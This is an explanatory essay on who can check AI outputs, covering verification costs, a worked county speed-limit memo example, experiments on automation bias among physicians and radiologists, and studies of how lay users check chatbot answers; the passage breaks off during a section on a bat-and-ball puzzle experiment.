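# Who can still check what AI produces?

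## What does it take to check an AI output?

People use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft research papers, legal memos, software and advice to governments. Some of this output is wrong, and the errors tend to look just like the correct parts. Checking an output, or verifying it, means finding out whether it is correct using evidence other than its plausibility or its producer's word.

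AI has reduced the cost of producing work much more than the cost of checking it. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray describes an economic model by Christian Catalini of the MIT Sloan School of Management and two co-authors, who expect this mismatch to limit what the economy gains from AI. It could also create a verification divide between people who can check AI outputs for themselves and those who must take them on trust.

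Engineers have worked with similar ideas for decades. The US standards agency NIST draws on the international standard ISO 9000:2015 in its glossary entry *verification*, which requires objective evidence that a product meets its specified requirements. NASA's *IV&V Overview* distinguishes this from validation, which means checking whether the product is the right one to build. A memo whose figures are all correct, for example, can still answer the wrong question. NASA also lists three conditions for independence: the checkers use their own expertise, their organisation decides what to test and how, and their budget doesn't come from the developer. For AI outputs, independent verification is checking by someone who neither made the output nor relies on its maker for the evidence. A consultant who tests a program only on data the vendor chose does not meet this definition.

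### Sounding right and being right

Careful prose used to be some evidence of careful work, since it took education and hours of editing. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) describes a reader who cares about quality *q* but sees only a signal *s* = *q* + *p*, where *p* is polish. While good work and polish go together, *s* is a fair guide to *q*. Cunningham argues that it becomes a worse guide once language models give everyone high polish. But the harm comes from polish that varies for reasons unrelated to quality, because if every document had exactly the same *p*, a reader could subtract it and recover *q*.

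In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) released up to June 2024. More complex writing went with better odds of publication among recent papers without signs of AI help, but with worse odds among AI-assisted papers. Publication is a rough proxy for quality, and the team could detect AI help only statistically, from abstracts. But the same reversal appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

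Readers do not seem to have learned to tell fluent fabrications from true text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, showed 81 people fluent summaries, some true and some fabricated. When participants saw only the text, they gave the fabrications a mean rating of 6.28 and the true summaries 5.78, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .43). When the researchers added an indicator of how much verified evidence supported each text, participants rated the true summaries 4.15 points higher than the fabrications. However, the researchers had set that indicator by hand, so it was always right. Their automatic version was only slightly better than guessing. On 200 answers, it scored 0.535 at spotting fabrications, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

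### Skill, time, access and equipment

A person checking an AI output needs knowledge of the subject, time, access to the underlying material, and the tools or computers to test it. They may have one of these and lack another.

Suppose a county council is deciding whether to lower the speed limit on residential streets, and an employee asks an AI system for a policy memo. The memo cites a journal article as evidence that lower limits cut pedestrian injuries by a quarter. It also reports that injuries fell 18 percent in a year on forty streets where the county already tried the lower limit. It comes with a 200-line script that computed the 18 percent from the county's collision records.

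Each of these is flawed. The article is real, but the streets in it got speed bumps along with the new limit. The county picked its forty streets after an unusually bad year, so injuries there would probably have fallen anyway (regression to the mean). The script drops every collision for which the police left the severity field blank.

| | Resident (lay reader) | County transport planner (professional) | Road-safety statistician (specialist) |
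|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | Can confirm that the article exists; may hit a paywall | Reads it and notices the speed bumps | Knows the article already |
| The 18 percent | Has no way to judge it | Remembers how the county chose the streets, but may not see why it matters | Would see the problem at once, but does not know how the county chose the streets |
| Script | Cannot read it | Can run it on the real records; reads code slowly | Reads it easily, but has no records to run it on |

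The planner knows the fact that invalidates the 18 percent figure, and the statistician has the knowledge to see that it does, so the error may well survive unless they talk. The planner also has only one afternoon before the council meets, while the statistician would want two weeks and data from some comparison streets. Equipment hardly matters here because any laptop can run the script, but it would matter a lot if the memo relied on a simulation of the whole region's traffic.

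Real reports have contained similar errors. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described a health-care report for a Canadian province in which the consultancy cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. The resident could have caught a citation like that with a library search. This kind of error may be disappearing, since the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for November 28 describes hallucinated references as possibly "a thing of the past". It is harder to catch a genuine article that does not support the sentence citing it.

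In another case, checking depended on access to the facts. In *KPMG pulled its AI report*, Constantin (2026) writes that KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after UBS, the NHS and other organisations said its claims about their use of AI were untrue. The organisations needed no special training to see this, because they had facts that an outside reader with a doctorate in computer science lacked.

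Access without skill does not help a reader much, though. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people source texts next to AI translations. Some saw translations that favoured easy reading, and others saw versions the researchers had revised to keep more of the source. For simple stories, people rated the revised versions higher. For dense literary and philosophical prose, the ratings showed no reliable difference, even though people could see the original. The ratings were for overall quality, so people might still have found the missing content if told to look for it.

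### Ways of checking

The most thorough way to check the county's memo is to analyze the collision records afresh and see whether 18 percent comes out. Even this can fail, because a second analyst who also compares the forty streets with their own bad year will make the same mistake. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) ranks scientific checks by depth. Running the supplied code shows only that it produces certain outputs. Reproduction recreates the result with much the same data and procedure. Independent replication tests the finding on new evidence, which for the county would mean other streets. Understanding a paper ranks below all of these, since a clear paper can still be wrong.

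Checking a sample takes less work than checking every record. The planner could compare 50 randomly chosen collision records with the police reports. If a share *e* of the records is wrong, the chance that *n* random records contain no error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If 2 percent of the records are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 36 percent chance of containing no errors, so a clean sample is less reassuring than it seems. At that error rate, the planner would need to check 149 records to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error.

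In a mechanical test, a program does the comparison. Someone makes up ten collisions, works out the right answer by hand, and runs the script on them. The fault shows up in seconds, but only if that person thought to include a collision with a blank severity field. Proof assistants, which check mathematical proofs mechanically, are the strictest tools of this sort. Tracing sources means opening the cited article and reading whether it supports the claim. That would turn up the speed bumps, but not show whether the article itself is any good.

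Often the only option left is to trust a check by someone else, such as the journal's referees, a statistician or a colleague who had a quick look. Philosophers who study trust in experts call this epistemic dependence, which means believing something on the word of others whose reasons one cannot assess. This is often sensible. But ten people who trust the same referee are still relying on one check, and for similar reasons Zong and Zhang would give less weight to checkers who share laboratories, models or code.

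### When checking costs less than producing

Checking an output can be far easier than producing it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes many attempts to solve but very little effort to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, however, takes roughly as much work as adding them. Other outputs are harder to check than to produce. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

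Computer science makes the idea precise with the class NP, which contains, roughly, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe, though no one has proved, that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, an online post debated at length in its comments, points out that NP includes only problems that are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than generating. For example, it is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

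Some commenters objected that the producer could include a proof that the program stops, and that the checker could send back anything too hard to follow. This seems right, since how hard an output is to check depends partly on what comes with it. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but confirming that the result is a product of exactly two primes is very hard unless the producer supplies the primes, which makes it easy. Cunningham advises asking a model for both an answer and a way to verify it, and Wei makes a similar point about preparing answer keys and test cases in advance.

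The effort needed to check a program like the county's script can vary widely. Wei thinks that checking somebody else's data-processing program takes about as long as writing it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) says that reviewing a 200-line script takes more effort than writing it, because the reviewer must first reconstruct the author's logic. A good set of tests might cut the job to minutes, but tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is usually quick, while establishing that there are none takes much longer. Wei says any layperson can tell whether a site like Instagram works properly. That is true of whether photographs load, but a layperson can't tell whether the site keeps passwords safe.

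Research on AI models has found that checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing one and sometimes harder. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to hard mathematics problems and judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of checking, because it is easier to judge a step correctly by luck than to write a correct one by luck. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes the opposite case, where a question has many right answers and producing one can be easier than judging any given answer. For plain facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares checking to picking a name from a list and producing to recalling it unaided. Picking the name is easier for a human checker only if they once knew it.

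Much policy work is hard to check. A forecast of road injuries in 2030 can't be checked until 2030. A strategy is even harder to check, because a county will follow one and never see how the alternative would have gone. To check a literature review, somebody has to open every cited paper, and even that won't reveal the relevant papers the review left out. Better models may not help checking keep up with production. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers, while someone still has to apply a better checker to each paper in turn.

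### An older problem

Psychologists and engineers worried about how people check machines long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants and flight decks where automatic controls had taken over routine work and human operators had to watch them. Engineers install these controls because the controls do the job better than the operator, but then ask the operator to make sure the controls are doing it well. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't check its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

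Attention was another difficulty. Even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it, and operators monitor a system poorly when it has worked for a long time. Monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works is now commonly called automation complacency. Later experiments added automation bias, in which people follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves, even when the recommendation is wrong. Bainbridge also noticed that the operators of the time relied on skills from their years of manual control, which later operators would not have. One suggestion was to make the computer work by methods, and at a speed, that a person could follow, even if this made it less efficient. A memo does not change while the planner reads it, but the planner has only one afternoon to check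 it.

In *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods (1985) considered computer programs that gave expert advice. The user is responsible for the outcome and can in principle overrule the program, but in practice can only accept or reject its output. Woods saw a danger that people would either reject everything or go along with everything, because the consequences of overruling the machine and being wrong would be too serious. The machine then has the authority in practice while the person keeps the responsibility, whereas people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over both. Woods also asked how much expertise a person needs to recognise a wrong answer from a machine, and reported that very little was known.

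Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, applies this double bind to generative AI in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026). A writer usually knows when a draft is good enough, but a checker has no obvious point at which to stop, because they don't know whether there is an error, where it might be, or what it would look like.

### What concentration would mean

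The worry that checking is concentrating in a few hands could mean that fewer people are able to check, that people check a smaller share of what AI produces, or that the checkers all depend on a few organisations for their models, data or computers. Murray reports that Catalini and his co-authors have a concern close to each of these. They worry that AI is taking over the junior work through which people learn to check, that firms ship code nobody has properly reviewed, and that AI checkers can share the assumptions of the systems they check.

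The number of people who can check AI outputs and the share of outputs they check can move in different directions. Suppose a county's staff produce 100 AI-written memos this year, and ten employees check 50 of them. Next year there are 1,000 memos, and forty employees with a new AI checking tool check 200. Four times as many people can check, but the share of memos checked has dropped from a half to a fifth. If all forty use the same company's tool, one blind spot could let the same error through in all 200. A county that allowed only twenty memos a year, and sent each to the same statistician, would have every memo checked, but only one person able to check them.

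## How often do trained professionals catch AI errors?

Forty county employees with a checking tool are useful only if they notice errors. Medicine is a good field for testing whether trained people do, because researchers can give doctors cases with a known diagnosis, ask for their opinion, then show them an AI's opinion and see how they respond. Doctors in these experiments caught some of the AI's errors but accepted many others. How many they caught depended a lot on how convincing the wrong advice looked.

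### Complacency and bias

Psychologists used to study automation complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. Complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A nurse preparing injections, for example, may stop glancing at a monitor that has been reliable all week. Automation bias leads people to miss problems because the machine did not flag them (errors of omission) and to act on its wrong recommendations (errors of commission). Experts were also prone to both. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented bias.

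*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. Of the cancers the AI missed, readers found a median of 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. Their gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong, so attention may explain the drop. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a set of cases with many AI errors.

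Inattention may not explain every missed error. Alberdi et al. (2009) argued that what looks like complacency may often be ordinary decision-making under uncertainty. If a doctor is 60 percent sure of a diagnosis and gets a different one from an adviser who is right 90 percent of the time, the adviser's answer is six times as likely to be right as the doctor's, provided their errors are independent (0.4 × 0.9 against 0.6 × 0.1). The doctor should therefore switch. Sometimes this will mean giving up a correct diagnosis, and paying closer attention to the adviser won't help unless it turns up new evidence about the patient. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

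### Measuring good and bad reliance

A useful measure of how people respond to AI advice has to separate correct advice from wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of rates for this in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions. The person answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. Reliance on correct advice (RAIR) is how often the person follows the advice when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Resistance to wrong advice (RSR) is how often the person rejects the advice when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

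RAIR = cases where the person switched to the right answer ÷ cases where only the AI was right

RSR = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ cases where only the person was right

Ideally, RAIR and RSR would both be 100 percent. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100 percent and an RSR of zero, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse.

Average accuracy mixes the two rates together. Let *a* be the share of all cases where only the AI is right at first, and *b* the share where only the person is. Then, leaving aside people who change their minds for other reasons:

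change in accuracy = *a* × RAIR − *b* × (1 − RSR)

With a good AI, *a* is much larger than *b*, so accuracy can rise a lot even if people hardly ever resist wrong advice, because they get little of it.

*Explain To Decide* (2023) cites a finding by Schemmer and colleagues that explanations affected how often people switched from a wrong answer to correct AI advice (RAIR), but had no significant effect on how often they kept a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong (RSR).

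The two rates are also limited in practice because somebody has to record the person's first answer. A county planner who opens the AI's memo before thinking about speed limits has no first answer to record. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of several such measures, says there is still little research on whether they are valid across different fields.

### A dermatology assistant that cites sources

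In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured these rates in 46 physicians from 21 countries. The team built CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then gives an answer with the passages it used. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they chose an answer, saw CORA's answer and cited passages, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own.

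Over the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8 percent to 82.6 percent. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. With CORA's help they corrected 110 wrong answers, but they abandoned 23 right ones. The table groups the decisions by who was right at the start. Some of its counts were calculated by subtraction from the published ones.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
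| Physician right at first | 473 decisions, 467 still right at the end | 48 decisions, 31 still right at the end |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 decisions, 110 right at the end | 44 decisions, none right at the end |

RAIR was 110 out of 171, or 64.3 percent, and RSR was 31 out of 48, or 64.6 percent. So the physicians were not simply deferring to CORA, but they gave up a correct answer about a third of the time when CORA contradicted it. (Six of the 23 abandoned answers seem to have been ones CORA agreed with, so wrong advice can't explain those.)

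CORA gave a wrong answer in 92 decisions, and the physician finished with the right one in 31 of them, about a third. RSR overstates how well the physicians caught errors because it leaves out the 44 decisions where they were wrong too.

If the physicians had given in all 48 times, a much worse result, their average accuracy would still have risen, to about 78 percent. If they had copied CORA's answer every time, they would have scored 87.5 percent, higher than they scored by checking it.

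The citations made a large difference. When CORA was wrong and physicians saw no passage that supported its answer, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92 percent). When at least one passage seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept the right one in only 8 of 23 (34.8 percent). Apparent support also helped physicians accept good advice, raising RAIR from 34 percent to 76.9 percent.

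The physicians had reason to take citations seriously. CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time on questions where most of the physicians who rated the citations found at least one supportive, compared with 65.8 percent on the others. Chanda and colleagues think the problem was passages that covered the right disease or drug but lacked the particular fact that would settle the question. The journal article in the county's memo is similar, because it is about lower speed limits but can't show what they achieve without speed bumps. Inattention seems an unlikely explanation, since the physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue.

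With only 23 cases, one physician deciding differently would change the rate by more than four percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 34.8 percent figure runs from 17 to 53 percent. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some of them may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already partly persuaded them. Testing this would require varying the citations while keeping the answers the same. The study also had no group that simply answered each question twice, so some of the overall improvement may have come from a second look.

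### What expertise buys

Sánchez considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) the clearest estimate of automation bias in diagnosis. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to make the supposed AI seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

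| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, and long experience made a difference only when they were wrong. A hospital that looked only at how its radiologists did with a reliable AI would have had trouble telling the veterans from the beginners. Even the veterans misread more than half of the mammograms that the AI had mislabelled. The study had only 27 readers across the three groups, and their mistakes did not affect any patients.

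A more recent study of pathologists, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), looks much less alarming at first. The researchers asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Participants did this first on their own, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working system that made its own mistakes, and it did badly on about half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum share of tumour cells that a laboratory needs for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, a participant who had been right at first followed the AI to the wrong side.

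That 7 percent is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared directly with Dratsch's figures. In the dermatology study, physicians who gave in to about a third of the wrong advice did so in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3 percent on the same basis. For Dratsch's 40 test mammograms, the equivalent figure is at most about 24 percent for inexperienced readers and 16 percent for very experienced ones, because some of them would have misjudged those mammograms anyway. There is still a gap between the 7 percent and Dratsch's results, but it is smaller than in the raw numbers.

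Rosbach and colleagues also found that the AI improved the pathologists' estimates on average. Without a time limit, their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But at the 25 percent threshold, which matters for the choice of test, pathologists using the AI corrected 29 wrong assessments and changed 38 correct ones to wrong ones. Some changes in both directions probably had nothing to do with the AI, because a pathologist who estimates 24 percent one week may well estimate 27 percent two weeks later.

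Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. People abandoned 19 right answers with the countdown and 19 without it, but their resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without. More experienced participants moved less towards the AI's estimate. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. This is a modest effect, and it concerns reliance in general, so it includes good advice that experienced people turned down.

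Expertise in AI does not seem to fully protect professionals from its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of participants in each group chose to consult the recommendations.

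Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations had planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. For top-choice diagnosis, it was 18.3 points. If these scores are averages over all six cases, and the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those three would be about twice as large.

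Every participant had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have done worse, so the trial does not show that the course was useless. Both groups had an AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from bad recommendations with the lost benefit of good ones. It does not show that flawed AI advice is worse than none.

### Errors doctors would have made anyway

A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI may have reached the same wrong conclusion alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) offers a way to estimate how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses as the conversation went on. In the others, it produced suggestions that the physician could not see.

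When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8 percent of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8 percent of the time if it was hidden, so most of the shared errors might have happened without the AI. The 17-point difference could also be due to chance (p = .09). The cases were deliberately hard, and hard cases may well lead doctors and AI systems to the same wrong answers. One author works for the company that makes the assistant, but hiding some suggestions was a good design choice that would make most other studies of this kind easier to interpret. A physician who makes the same error independently is still no better as a check than one who copies it, because the error goes uncaught in both cases.

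The way an AI presents its advice may also affect how often professionals catch its errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, now an old model, with its errors left in. Radiologists who saw a plain diagnosis gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4 in 25 to 31 percent of the cases it got wrong, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so in about 30 percent. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave GPT-4's wrong first choice 63 to 80 percent of the time.

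This is surprising, because a list of alternatives seems like a good way to keep an open mind. But GPT-4 got only four to seven of the 20 cases wrong, depending on the format, so a few unusual cases could account for much of the difference. Spitzer and colleagues recommend step-by-step explanations, which raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working without AI. But GPT-4 was also right more often in that format (80 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent for the plain diagnosis and 65 percent for the first item on the list). The advantage of step-by-step explanations remained after one statistical adjustment for this, but it was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

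Evidence from real clinics is harder to find. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some physicians received a chatbot's assessment of their patients and others did not. The researchers could not tell the two groups' clinical notes apart, which they take as strong evidence that physicians were not copying the chatbot. This is mildly reassuring, but the notes would also look alike if the physicians had barely used the assessments, and the comparison does not show how many wrong assessments they caught.

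### When a better average is enough

More correct diagnoses overall can sometimes justify using AI, even if professionals miss many of its errors. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard two readers. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and did 44 percent less reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which would include many that the readers had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76). The AI made errors at its natural rate, on real patients, and the researchers followed the women long enough to see many of the consequences. They did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses. Still, the results give this screening programme good reason to use the AI, whether or not its radiologists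 are good at catching the AI's mistakes.

But access to AI does not always improve accuracy. Sánchez also reports a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76 percent for those with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians may have been rejecting good advice, but the trial did not test why they gained so little. Sánchez suggests that a reader can check a marked spot on a mammogram just by looking at it, while checking a fluent diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. This is plausible and consistent with checking being only sometimes easier than producing, but nobody has tested it directly.

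Average accuracy can rise even as serious errors become more common, because it doesn't account for the consequences of each error. In the pathology study, the estimates got closer to the truth overall, but more of them fell on the wrong side of the cutoff for which test a patient can have.

Whether advice raises accuracy also depends on how good the AI is, which can change when a hospital uses it on different patients. At the rates in the dermatology study, advice helps on average until the cases where only the physician is right outnumber those where only the AI is right by about 1.8 to 1 (0.643 ÷ 0.354). The actual ratio was 48 to 171, well below that limit. When a citation seems to support the AI's answer, the limit drops to about 1.2 to 1, because physicians then accept both good and bad answers more readily. Someone whose job is to notice that the AI has stopped working well needs a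 high RSR, meaning they usually keep their own correct answer when the AI is wrong. Good average accuracy last year is weak evidence that they do.

Dratsch and colleagues planted errors in 30 percent of the test suggestions, which Sánchez says is far more than in clinical use, and Qazi and colleagues planted them in half of the cases. These high error rates exaggerate the total harm the AI would do, but it is less clear whether they also exaggerate the chance that doctors miss any particular error. Frequent errors might put doctors on their guard, in which case they would miss a larger share of errors in a clinic where the AI is nearly always right. Research on complacency gives some reason to expect this. CORA made unplanted errors in one decision out of eight, and physicians still ended up with the wrong answer in about two-thirds of those decisions.

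Doctors cannot detect some AI failures by checking one case at a time, however carefully they do it. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor might notice that a particular alert was wrong, but would have needed the records of thousands of patients, including those who triggered no alert, to learn how often the model failed.

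## Can people without expertise check what AI tells them?

A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis can compare it with years of training, but someone who asks a chatbot about tenancy law often has nothing to compare the answer with. They judge it by how well it reads, how sure it sounds, whether it cites sources, which company made the chatbot, and whether it fits what they already believed. In experiments, these cues did little to separate an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. But people can check better than they usually do. When researchers paid participants for right answers and told them how they were doing, they rejected wrong advice about twice as often.

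### What people go by

How well an answer reads is almost no help in judging whether it is true. In a study by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, people rated fluent fabrications about as highly as true summaries. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students question nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of the answers. The students' satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, even with chatbots whose references had scored poorly for accuracy.

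The number of citations in a chatbot's answer is little guide to how well the evidence supports it. When Ouyang and Narechania put the same 30 questions to each chatbot several times in July 2025, Claude returned exactly ten references every time, so its count can't have depended on the strength of the evidence. The quality of the references did differ between chatbots, from 11.65 to 15.48 out of 20 on a standard checklist. A chatbot's brand is therefore some guide to the quality of its references, but it can't help a reader tell that chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, because the company's reputation applies equally to both.

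In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested several other cues. They asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the greatest plant diversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could look things up anywhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

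People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, as they would if they mostly went along with it. People who felt familiar with a topic showed the same pattern. They may have been agreeing with what they already believed, because the researchers chose wrong answers that often turn up in search results, and someone who half-remembers the topic may well recognise one. Confidence was a better sign, since people who felt surer of their final answer were more often right when the chatbot was wrong.

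The chatbot's tone also affected whether participants agreed with it. Some got a version that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis but gave the same facts as the neutral version. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high as with the neutral version. The effect on right answers was nearly as large but just short of statistical significance, so a friendly tone may make people more inclined to agree whether or not the answer is right.

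### How often people look at the sources

Citations can still help someone who opens them, but few people do. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025. About 18 percent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary at the top of the page. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1 percent of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of these visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary.

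The difference remained after the researchers accounted for search wording and each person's habits, but they could not show that the summaries caused it. Many of these searches, such as looking up when a shop closes, would have needed little or no checking.

People click somewhat more in the laboratory, where they know researchers are watching. Ouyang and Narechania instructed the students in their study to judge accuracy, but even with ChatGPT, where the students checked most, they clicked on only about 12 percent of the references. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), participants averaged between 0.32 and 0.85 source clicks each, depending on how the chatbot displayed its sources, and most opened none. They clicked least when they could preview a source by hovering over it, perhaps because the preview seemed enough.

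Counting clicks on citations misses people who check elsewhere. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, links supplied by the chatbot made up only 1 percent of the non-AI pages participants opened, so those who wanted to check mostly did their own searches. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened non-AI pages for all six questions, while 63 opened none. Participants probably checked more than people usually do, because the chatbot had a search button next to it and the researchers paid a small bonus for accuracy.

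Participants were also no more likely to open a web page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, and those who opened more web pages were no more accurate. The choice of questions may explain the second result, since the wrong answers were errors that often appear in search results. Consulting another AI was associated with higher accuracy, but this was clear only when the first chatbot had been right.

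### What people say about their checking

In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) describe six studies with 1,341 participants in which they developed and tested a 13-item questionnaire, the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale. It asks people whether they verify AI output, try to understand how AI works, and think about the consequences of relying on it.

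In the sixth study, 191 adults judged 12 statements from a chatbot, half of them false. Half of the statements linked to a relevant source, and the rest had an irrelevant link, a broken link or no link. People who scored higher on the questionnaire reported checking more statements. They also judged statements more accurately, by about 7 percentage points for each point on the scale.

These effects are small. Scores explained about 6 percent of the variation in accuracy and only 2 percent of the variation in how much people said they had checked a few minutes earlier. The second figure is based entirely on self-reports, so it can't show how much anyone actually checked. But it suggests that a survey asking people whether they usually check AI answers would be a poor substitute for browsing logs.

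High scorers had their clearest advantage on statements without a useful link. Lau and colleagues think the high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere, but they may instead have guessed more. The researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so someone who replaced every "unsure" with a coin toss would get about half of those statements right without checking anything.

Chatbot usage data can avoid the problems of self-report, but it doesn't show what people do outside the chat. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude. When Claude produced something such as a document, an app or a piece of code, users gave more detailed instructions, but checked facts 3.7 percentage points less often and questioned Claude's reasoning 3.1 points less often. Finished-looking work may discourage questions. Users may also have checked the work outside the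 chat, by running the code or showing the document to a colleague, which is often a better check than asking Claude.

### Following a wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied what happens when people can consult an AI that is often wrong. Its three experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Checking the ten-cent answer takes no expertise, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

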